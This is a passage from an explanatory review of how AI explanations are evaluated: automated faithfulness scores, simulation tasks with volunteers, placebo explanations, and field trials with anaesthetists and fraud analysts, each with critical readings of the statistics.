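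The 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases in all, one at a time. The screen showed the model's risk score, the case data and, except in the control condition, an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with short written reasons. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence (weak, moderate or strong) and the explanation (clear or confusing). The layout was the same for every variant, and the analysis adjusted for case difficulty and reviewer experience.

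The results are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from the control. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their odds would be 4 to 1, and a ratio of 1.19 would raise their accuracy to about 83%. The control had no explanation to rate for clarity, so the clarity ratios compare each variant with the average explanation.

| Variant | What replaces a missing fact | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
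|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | The average value | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Any value in a set range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from another case | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Values taken separately from different cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
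| Conditional | Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values that would change the output | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No variant reliably changed accuracy. Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline variants. The variants with the best automated scores did worst on clarity. The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the lowest clarity rating. The filtered conditional variant scored best on insertion, sparsity and contrastivity, but participants also found it confusing.

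The team then tested whether the scores for individual explanations predicted how people rated them. No standard score was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and more selective explanations were associated with lower confidence. This is evidence against the assumption that brevity helps, but it is limited because reviewers saw bars for only four of the 54 inputs in each fraud-data transaction. They could not see how the rest of the credit was distributed.

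The accuracy result doesn't show that explanations make no difference. The best estimate is an odds ratio of 1.19 with a standard error of 0.23, which is compatible with values from about 0.81 to 1.74. For people who start at 80% accuracy, that means ending up between 76% and 87%. A bank would care about a change of that size in either direction, and the audit can't rule it out.

The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently" raise confidence is also overstated. All eight ratios are above 1, but the uniform variant's 1.02 is almost no change, and the marginal, joint-marginal and zero-baseline increases are small enough to be due to chance. The text singles out only the three largest increases.

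Two of those three were also approximated less accurately than most variants. To make the explanations fast enough for a live system, the team trained neural networks to approximate the slow Shapley calculation. The networks' top input matched that of the full calculation in 80% to 90% of cases for most variants, but in 63% for the conditional variant and 53% for the counterfactual variant. Because the explanations that raised confidence most were also the least accurate approximations, their effect may come partly from the approximation, and it would be premature to blame the definitions themselves.

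Only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and for four of the five datasets, only 10% to 13% of reviewers said they knew the field. They worked in a sandbox, where wrong decisions had no real consequences. So despite its realistic screens, the audit is closer to a human-grounded test than to an application-grounded one. Earlier fraud experiments with professionals are better evidence about real work.

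The audit did not test whether the automated scores predict accuracy, which is what a bank most needs to know. Comparing the variants could hardly have shown this, because accuracy did not reliably differ between them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call the rise in confidence a severe risk of automation bias. That warning is reasonable, but they did not report whether explanations made people accept more wrong advice, which would be direct evidence of harm.

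Feedzai sells fraud detection, but its commercial interest probably didn't bias the results in its favor, since the company would presumably have preferred to find that explanations make analysts more accurate. Outsiders can't repeat the part of the study that uses card-payment data, because those data are proprietary, but the team has released the individual case reviews and the code for the public datasets.

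### What a good score supports

A good automated score supports a claim about the property it measures, under the procedure that produced it. If an explanation does well on a deletion test, a bank can say that replacing the top-ranked inputs with average values quickly changes this model's output, but not that its credit officers will understand the explanation or make better decisions with it. The pneumonia model's misleading asthma term could pass the same test. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* recommends keeping claims this narrow and reporting when scores disagree instead of picking the favourable one.

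Sometimes a narrow claim about the model is enough. If a bank must tell a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, it needs to know whether those reasons drove the model's output, and a well-chosen faithfulness score can help it find out. Developers can also use the scores to debug a model, much as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues advise.

A bad score can justify dropping an explanation if the job requires the missing property. Failing a faithfulness test is serious for an explanation meant to show why the model flagged a payment. A poor sparsity score is a much weaker reason to drop one, because people sometimes prefer a fuller explanation.

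Before a score can replace testing with people, someone has to check it against how well people perform the task, as Moshkovitz and colleagues propose. A bank would need to repeat that check when the task or the type of explanation changed, since the links Liedeker and colleagues found in one dataset disappeared or reversed in another.

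## Tests with people on simplified tasks

Automated scores can't show what a person takes from an explanation. The next cheapest test is to give volunteers a small task that depends on the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim described three such tasks in 2017, and researchers still use them.

### Three standard designs

| Design | What people see | What they do | What researchers score | What a good result supports |
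|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Two explanations | Pick the better one | How often each one wins | People prefer this explanation |
| Forward simulation | A case and an explanation | Predict the model's output | How often they match the model | The explanation tells people something about how the model behaves |
| Counterfactual simulation | A case, the model's output and an explanation | Say what change would alter the output, or predict the output after a change | Whether the model really responds that way | People can tell which facts matter to the model, and in which direction |

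In a forced choice, credit officers might see two charts explaining the same 40% risk, one with two bars and one with ten, and pick the one they prefer. If they had no preference, they would pick each chart about half the time. If they pick one chart 80% of the time, it is clearly more popular, but they may have misread it, and it may be wrong about the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this design a basic test of face validity, meaning whether something looks right.

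In forward simulation, each prediction either matches the model's output or doesn't, but the results can easily mislead. The explanation may give the answer away, as LIME can when it includes the model's predicted probability. Researchers can avoid this by explaining some cases and testing people on others. Volunteers may also ignore the explanation and judge each applicant for themselves. If the model is right about 90% of applicants, someone who knows lending well could match its output nearly 90% of the time without understanding the model. Including equal numbers of cases where the model is right and wrong removes that advantage.

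In counterfactual simulation, people answer questions about a change to a case. In the 2017 version, a volunteer says what would have to be different for the applicant to be rated a lower risk. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead edited the case themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to run on a large scale.

This design can catch a misreading that a forced choice between two charts could never reveal. If people saw the bank's chart with "income +7, late payments +23" and were asked what the model would estimate without the income figure, many would presumably subtract 7 from 40 and answer 33%, but the model's actual estimate is 30%.

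Success on either simulation test is evidence that people understand something about the model, but not that they will make good decisions with it. A doctor who correctly predicts that the pneumonia model will rate an asthmatic patient as low risk may still wrongly trust that rating.

### Which explanations helped people predict a model

Other researchers had run simulation tests before 2020, but Hase and Bansal say theirs were the first to isolate the effect of the explanation. Thirty-two undergraduates, who had each taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers. They worked with a neural network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, or one that used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

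In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how the model would respond to edited cases, first without explanations of the original cases and then with them. The score was the change in accuracy between the two rounds.

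The experiment compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchor, prototype, decision boundary, and a combination of all four. Anchor gives a rule under which the model nearly always produces the same output. The prototype method shows a similar known example, and the decision-boundary method makes small edits to a case until the output flips.

| Explanation | Personal records | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
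|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | **+11.3** | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The changes are in percentage points, and the table divides the same answers in two ways, by type of data and by type of test. Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant. Both estimates are very imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME on personal records and about 1 to 18 points for prototypes in the counterfactual test.

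Even these two results are weak evidence. With 20 comparisons and a 5% threshold, chance would produce about one significant result. No group of students went through both rounds without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the examples a second time. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the intervals are so wide, and add that other methods may help by amounts their study couldn't detect.

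An explanation can be accurate and still not help. In one case, the model had rated a review as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The edited review said "teary" instead. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so students couldn't use it to predict the new rating. The rating became negative, and only 7 of 13 answers were right across all the explanation methods.

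Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. On personal records, the combined explanation scored 5.1, second only to LIME, although it had improved prediction accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. In the counterfactual tests, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with anything from a 3-point fall in accuracy to a 5-point rise. The ratings were therefore little help in identifying which explanations improved predictions.

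Newer results are not much more encouraging. In a 2026 experiment with highlighted graphs, Baer and colleagues gave people 20 practice rounds with feedback, then tested them on 20 more graphs. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. People averaged 69% when the highlighting was fully correct, 62.5% when it overlapped by 85% with what the simulated AI used, and 54% and 52.5% at the two lowest levels of overlap.

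Even with fully correct highlighting, only some people did well, and at the two lowest levels of correctness nobody scored above 75%. Poor explanations mostly reduced how many people worked out the pattern at all.

Baer and colleagues then asked participants to describe the pattern, which was a local peak or trough. Of the 51 people who had seen fully correct highlighting, only 14 identified it, and 31 named something else. Some people who had predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern. A credit officer could likewise do well on a prediction test and still give an applicant the wrong reason for the bank's refusal.

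### Does a simplified task predict a real one?

A bank or hospital needs to know whether success at predicting a model's output carries over to making decisions with the model. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of food and a simulated AI. The AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and was wrong a quarter of the time.

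The AI gave two kinds of explanation. Example-based explanations showed four other plates that it had identified as similar, and ingredient lists named the foods it had recognised. Each participant saw 12 plates with one kind and 12 with the other.

In the prediction task, 183 online workers saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other workers made their own judgments about the plates. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw them with explanations.

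| Measure | Prediction task | Decision task |
|---|---|---|
| Which explanation most people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Which AI most people trusted more | The one with examples (58%) | The one with ingredient lists (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI made a mistake, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

When people had to make the decision themselves, their preference reversed, and they preferred the explanation that was worse at helping them spot the AI's mistakes. A developer who asked users of the finished system which version they liked would have chosen the wrong one.

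Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. People predicting an AI's decision from its explanation have to study the explanation, but people judging a plate of food can skip it and accept the AI's recommendation. In the prediction task, people found the ingredient lists more demanding. The researchers suspect that people in the decision task avoided that effort by relying on the AI, and perhaps also took a more demanding explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

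A small follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people did the decision task in person while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task. Speaking aloud may have made them examine the explanations more closely. If so, a hospital that asks doctors to talk through their reasoning during a trial could be misled about what they do on an ordinary shift.

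The reversal in preference is convincing, partly because the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the prediction task failed to predict performance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either task, so the prediction task was accurate on that measure. It did not reveal the difference in how people handled the AI's mistakes, but that difference is based on only about three wrong recommendations per person for each explanation. A study that reported only overall accuracy would not have shown the difference either, because the AI was usually right and people did slightly better with the ingredient lists in those cases.

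Explanations of either kind raised accuracy from 68% with recommendations alone to 74%. This result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats 2,016 answers as independent although they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom saw no explanation. For wrong recommendations, the paper compares the two kinds of explanation only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either one made people better or worse at rejecting those recommendations than they would have been without an explanation.

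Buçinca and colleagues count their decision task as application-grounded, since the general public would be the intended users. But online workers judging photographs are in a very different situation from a doctor with a patient. One experiment with two explanations shows that simplified tasks can mislead, though not that they always do. Other studies have found similar problems, including Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment with readable models, in which better predictions of the model's output came with more missed large mistakes. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kares and colleagues in which ratings, simplified tasks and automated scores gave conflicting results about which of three kinds of heat map was best.

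Baer and colleagues defend forward simulation as a minimum requirement, arguing that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting. This is a reasonable way to screen out explanations, but it could reject some that would help experts, because their task deliberately prevented people from using any knowledge of the subject. An explanation that means nothing to a volunteer might remind a doctor to check something important.

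### Placebo explanations

People may do better with an explanation than without one simply because the extra text makes them slow down. Researchers can measure that effect by comparing no explanation with a placebo, such as a sentence that restates the advice or a chart that assigns credit at random. Comparing the placebo with the real explanation then measures the effect of the explanation's content. Researchers have also used placebos with professional fraud analysts.

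The placebo explanation has to be believable. Otherwise, a real explanation could do better just because the placebo made people's judgments worse. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment with 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder for them to judge how well a system performed.

Shymanski and colleagues cite a small 2019 study of a nutrition app in which placebo explanations raised trust about as much as real ones. In their own November 2025 paper, online workers solved up to ten practice chess puzzles that taught two tactics, forks and pins, and then up to five test puzzles. When a worker made a wrong move during practice, a chess assistant recommended the best move. One group saw only the recommendation. The placebo group also read sentences such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third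 group was told which tactic the move used, for example that a pawn was attacking the king and rook at once.

The score rewarded solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

For example, a puzzle solved in 2 moves and 50 seconds scores 0.10. On the test puzzles, where nobody had help, the average scores were 0.129 for real explanations, 0.102 for placebos and 0.110 for no explanation. For a two-move solution, the difference between real explanations and placebos corresponds to taking about 30 seconds instead of 48.

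People given real explanations did significantly better than people given placebos, but not significantly better than people given no explanations. The placebo group did well during practice, when the assistant was correcting them, but their performance fell by about a fifth in the test. If the study had tested people only while they had the assistant's help, the placebo explanations would have looked useful.

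The satisfaction survey found no significant difference between any of the groups. The placebo group was no more satisfied than the group without explanations, so the data don't support the paper's claim that most explanations raise satisfaction. The data support a narrower criticism of surveys, that people's opinions alone would have given no reason to prefer a real chess lesson to a sentence with no information in it.

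Two features of the study limit what it shows about AI explanations. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the explanations taught people why a move was good rather than how a model had chosen it. The researchers also excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. This removed many of the worst performances, so the scores describe people who coped fairly well with the puzzles.

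### Weaknesses in published studies

The experiments described so far are better than most. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers with user studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. The studies also poorly represented real users and their working conditions.

A missing baseline can make a small benefit look large. In the food experiment, people with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 46% for people with no AI. Without the group that saw only recommendations, a reader might credit explanations with the whole 28-point gain, when the recommendations account for 22 points of it.

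Tests are unrealistic partly because of who takes part. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers with user studies. In 152 of them, the intended users were only lay people. In just 23, they were specialists such as doctors or lawyers, alone or together with technical experts.

Peters and Carman's main criticism concerns the number of participants. Researchers use a power analysis before a study begins to calculate how many people they need for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no such analysis. Of all 220 papers, 194 gave no reason for their sample size, although a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies would have counted.

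A small study can easily miss a real benefit or harm, and careful planning doesn't always prevent this. Baer and colleagues calculated that about 50 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points. But people who saw fully correct highlighting varied more than expected, so the study could not establish whether the 6.6-point gap between them and the 85% group was real or due to chance.

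Peters and Carman also found that 150 papers generalised too broadly, for example by reporting what "users prefer" instead of what their participants preferred. Of the 152 papers on lay people, 107 showed no sign of checking whether participants had a technical background, which can change how people respond to explanations.

Their complaint about sample sizes is stronger than the one about generalisation. They classified a paper as generalising if it contained a single broad sentence, so the count partly reflects writing habits. They also report no significant link between broader claims and larger samples in quantitative papers. However, when they excluded work not yet peer-reviewed, the papers with broader claims did have larger samples.

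These weaknesses make it hard to combine the evidence. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* groups user studies by whether they measure trust, understanding, usability or how well people and AI perform together. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that results on these measures are often inconsistent, mainly because researchers use different methods. So a hospital can't assume that an explanation that "worked" in a published study did what the hospital needs.

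### Plausibility and faithfulness

One objection to testing with people at all is that they reward explanations that sound plausible. Bernease Herman (2017) warned about this, and Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg (2020) argued that human judgements of an explanation's quality can't establish its faithfulness. A volunteer can't see what the model computed, so she can only compare the explanation with the reasons she would expect.

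In the pneumonia model, asthma *lowered* the estimated risk. A doctor would probably rate the true explanation poorly and prefer a false one in which asthma raised the risk. Choosing explanations by their ratings would then hide the fault that the doctor needed to see.

Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

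The objection rules out using ratings and forced choices as evidence of faithfulness, but it is weaker against tests that measure behaviour. A doctor who believed the false asthma explanation would predict that the model gives asthmatic patients a higher risk, and a simulation test would show that her prediction was wrong. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, substantially incorrect highlighting reduced participants' accuracy. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so the ratings were uninformative when a warning would have been most useful.

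Behaviour can't establish faithfulness either. Accuracy was about the same at 70% and 55% overlap, although one explanation was clearly less correct. People can also predict a model well for the wrong reason. Suppose a bank's model relies on applicants' postcodes, but its explanations name income. If richer people live in certain postcodes, volunteers who believe the explanations will predict the model fairly accurately, and a credit officer may never learn that the model relies on postcodes.

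Faithfulness therefore needs a separate check, which could be simple for the bank. A developer can change the postcode while keeping income the same and see whether the model's estimate changes. If it does, the bank should correct the explanation before asking anyone to use it. If the explanation passes, behavioural tests can show whether it helps people, and ratings can show whether they are willing to read it.

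## Tests with professionals on their real work

Few researchers have tested AI explanations on professionals doing their own jobs. One study with anaesthetists and two with the same three fraud analysts show how easily the result can change depending on the comparison group or on which mistakes count as costly.

### Four requirements

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, set four requirements for showing that an explanation is useful in practice:

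1. The real task, with a measure of success that reflects what the organisation wants.
2. Real data from the setting where people will use the system.
3. Real users, who do this job and know the field.
4. Sound inference, which means suitable comparison groups, enough cases to detect a difference that matters, and an analysis that accounts for uncertainty.

Amarasinghe and three co-authors had proposed the first three in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), where they asked separately for control and treatment groups. They found that earlier studies repeatedly lacked at least one element. For instance, Caruana and colleagues built their pneumonia model from real patient data and for a real decision, but did not test whether it helped doctors decide.

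The requirements also depend on one another. Experts develop a sense of how common a problem is, so real fraud analysts may judge badly if researchers give them an unrealistic mix of orders. A trial with the right people and the right data can still mislead a bank if it scores their decisions by a measure that doesn't matter to the bank.

### Five anaesthetists and a missing comparison

During surgery, the oxygen in a patient's blood can fall dangerously low (hypoxaemia), and monitors show the fall only once it has begun. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a system built using records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals to give earlier warning. During an operation, Prescience estimates the risk that oxygen saturation will drop to 92% or lower within five minutes,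 and uses Shapley values to show which facts raise or lower that risk. The display might show that the odds are 2.4 times normal, and that the patient's high body-mass index and shallow breaths are among the reasons.

The team replayed recorded operations to five practising anaesthetists and asked them to rate the risk. There were 198 ratings to make at the start of operations and 523 during them. Each anaesthetist used Prescience for about half the cases, and nobody rated the same case both with and without it.

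The score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a case that led to hypoxaemia received a higher risk rating than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Rating made | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with risk estimate and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During the operation | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

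The anaesthetists did much better with Prescience, and the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the system gave them a number and reasons together, and no group saw the number alone. An anaesthetist who ignored the reasons and copied the number would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, which is better than the group did with the number and reasons together. The number could therefore account for the whole improvement.

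The explanations may have done some harm. Lundberg and colleagues point out that when the anaesthetists moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. Perhaps the listed reasons encouraged them to second-guess a good estimate, or perhaps they would have moved even further from it without the reasons. A test arm with the estimate but no reasons would have shown which. Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same criticism of the study's 2018 journal version.

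The test also didn't measure the most plausible benefit of explanations, which is that a reason such as shallow breathing suggests what an anaesthetist could adjust, while a high number is only a warning. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the risk prediction comes from drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control. Rating the risk in a recording doesn't show whether a doctor would act sooner or do the right thing.

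The recordings also differed from an ordinary day in the operating theatre. The team chose them so that about half the operations, and a third of the moments during operations, led to hypoxaemia. It left out moments when the oxygen reading was borderline. Doctors may respond differently to a warning after long stretches in which nothing happens.

These points matter for the study's claim that doctors in the United States could anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year with Prescience. The figure assumes that they now anticipate 15% of episodes and would anticipate 30% with the system. It estimates the possible effect of the whole system and doesn't measure the effect of the explanations.

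Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live operations. In August 2026, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang) still listed the lack of prospective trials and of a standard way to evaluate explanations among the field's critical gaps.

### The first fraud experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, did include a score-only arm. They worked with an online retailer whose model gives each order a fraud score. The model settles the clear cases automatically, and analysts review the uncertain ones. The three participants were professional fraud analysts who already used the system, unlike most reviewers in the 2026 audit of Shapley explanations.

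The analysts reviewed 1,300 past orders in three stages. They first saw only the order data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method designed for models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed the six facts with the largest attributions, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it.

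| What analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

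The score appears to have made analysts perform worse, and the explanations appear to have recovered part of the loss. Without the score-only arm, a reader would compare 62.0% with 56.5% to 59.7% and conclude that the explanations made analysts slightly worse.

But the gains from adding explanations may be due to chance. Jesus and colleagues report that no explanation significantly improved accuracy over the score alone. They had sized the explanation groups to detect differences of about 15 percentage points, and the gains were between 5.5 and 8.7 points. The fall in accuracy from 62.0% to 51.0% is also uncertain, because its *p*-value of 0.08 is below the study's cut-off of 0.10 but above the more usual 0.05.

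Half of the orders in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the retailer's real review queue. The analysts seem to have kept their working habits, since they approved roughly three-quarters of the orders or more in every group. People who expect 15% of orders to be fraudulent will miss many frauds when the share is half, so these accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well the analysts do at work.

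### Putting a price on mistakes

Accuracy counts a mistake on a $20 order the same as one on a $2,000 order. It also treats blocking an honest customer as equal to letting a thief through. For their own experiment at the same retailer, Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

dollar regret = [Σ (β + δλ) × *v* over blocked legitimate orders + Σ α × *v* over approved frauds] / [Σ (1 + λ) × *v* over all legitimate orders]

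Here *v* is the value of an order in dollars. A longer, earlier version of the paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (2022), explains how the team chose the other values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Future business from a customer, as a multiple of this order | 3 | Customers returned 2.3 times in a year on average |
| β | Chance of losing the sale after blocking a legitimate order | 0.5 | No usable data, so an even chance |
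| δ | Chance of losing the customer for good | 0.1 | Advice from the analysts |
| α | Cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the order | 3 | Advice from the analysts |

If an analyst blocks a legitimate $100 order, the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 in future business, so the expected cost is $50 + $30 = $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.

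The paper gives α as −3, but in the printed formula that would make every approved fraud reduce the regret, so the cost should be entered as 3. The published results support this reading. If all orders were the same size, the error rates of the score-only arm would give a regret of 9.1% with a cost of 3, close to the reported 8.9%, and a negative regret with −3.

In an example with 100 orders of $100 each, 15 are fraudulent. The 85 legitimate orders are worth $400 each when future business is included, so the possible revenue is $34,000. Two analysts who each make ten mistakes can have very different results.

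| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Blocks 10 legitimate orders | Approves 10 frauds |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Money lost | $800 | $3,000 |
| Dollar regret | 2.4% | 8.8% |

Their accuracy is equal, but the second analyst costs the retailer almost four times as much. Someone who approved every order without looking would be right 85% of the time but lose $4,500, or 13.2% of the possible revenue. A test of accuracy alone would rank that person above the professionals in the second experiment, whose accuracy never exceeded 83.2%.

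Dollar regret makes sense only alongside decision time, because analysts in the experiment could also escalate an order to a senior colleague. The team assumed that the colleague would always decide correctly and added ten minutes to the decision time. An analyst who escalated every order would therefore have no regret.

The costs are partly guesses, especially the chance of losing a sale. The team tried many other combinations of values, with the cost of a fraud ranging from one to six times the order value. None produced a significant difference in regret between any of the groups.

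### The second fraud experiment

The same three analysts took part, and the retailer used the same kind of model. This time, 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the real queue, and the analysts could approve, decline or escalate. Each of the seven groups contained 500 orders, none of which the analysts had seen before.

Two groups had placebo explanations. One kind listed six facts picked at random from the order. The other listed facts that could hardly matter, such as the last two digits of the card number or whether the price contained a 4. Both looked like real explanations, with red and green markings.

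| What analysts saw | Dollar regret | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
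| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random facts | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The model's score cut the average time by 28 seconds and the escalation rate by more than half, and it raised accuracy by almost six points. It did not significantly reduce dollar regret, because analysts blocked fewer legitimate orders but caught about the same share of fraud.

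Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or escalations. SHAP slowed analysts by about 16 seconds an order and TreeInterpreter by about 14. The increase of about six seconds with LIME was not significant. Analysts took 79.2 seconds an order with data alone and 67.3 with SHAP, so without the score-only arm, SHAP would have appeared to save about 12 seconds an order.

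Part of the delay comes from the ten minutes added for each escalation. Analysts escalated one more order in every hundred with SHAP than with the score alone, which adds six seconds to the average. They spent the remaining ten seconds or so on the order themselves. For TreeInterpreter, the same subtraction leaves about 11 seconds. The difference in escalations was small enough to be chance, so ten seconds is probably a better estimate than 16 of the time that reading the explanation added.

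Analysts were more confident when they had explanations. They gave the highest confidence rating to 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were statistically significant. Regret was also highest with LIME, although that difference could be due to chance.

Real explanations did not lead to better decisions than placebos. The analysts could tell the two apart, since they were less confident with random or irrelevant facts and rated the available information lower than when they had no explanation. But this did not make them escalate more orders, so noticing that an explanation was poor evidently didn't help them decide what to do about the order.

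### What the two experiments agree on

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as drastically different from that of the 2021 study. They wrongly write that the earlier team attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to the explanations. Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score-only arm was not significant, and accuracy was lower with explanations than with data alone. The error is surprising because four people are authors of both papers. The 2021 abstract may have contributed to the error. In it, Jesus and colleagues write that all the explanations improved accuracy over the score, but they don't mention that chance could explain the improvement.

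Neither experiment showed that explanations helped these analysts make more correct decisions than the score alone did. The evidence against the three methods is therefore more consistent than the 2024 paper suggests, although both experiments come from one retailer and three people.

The two experiments conflict most clearly on the model's score, which appeared to lower accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by almost six in the second. The realistic share of fraud in the second experiment is a plausible reason, because analysts could rely on their usual expectations. But the second team also added an escalation option and used more orders, and the analysts had more practice with the experiment by then, so nobody can say which change reversed the result. Varying only the share of fraud would test the most likely explanation.

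### Why the explanations may not have helped

The analysts saw only orders that were hard for the model to classify. The model approved orders with a score below 500 out of 1,000 and declined those above 617, so most orders in the review queue scored in between. An explanation of a middling score usually has to report some facts that suggest fraud and others that count against it, and the analysts could already see those facts in the order data.

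Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, checked whether the explanations contained any unused information about fraud. They trained a second model to stand in for the analyst, using the order data, risk score and explanation for each of 1,000 orders to predict which were fraudulent. They then tested it on 500 more orders and compared it with a version that received no explanations.

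| Explanation | Dollar regret of the simulated analyst | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 4.7% to 12.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 5.4% to 8.7% |
| SHAP | 8.1% | 5.2% to 10.5% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 6.1% to 13.1% |

The intervals overlap so much that none of the explanations clearly beat the version without one. This fits the idea that the explanations had little to add, since even a program that read every line got no clear benefit from them. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of model might have found something useful.

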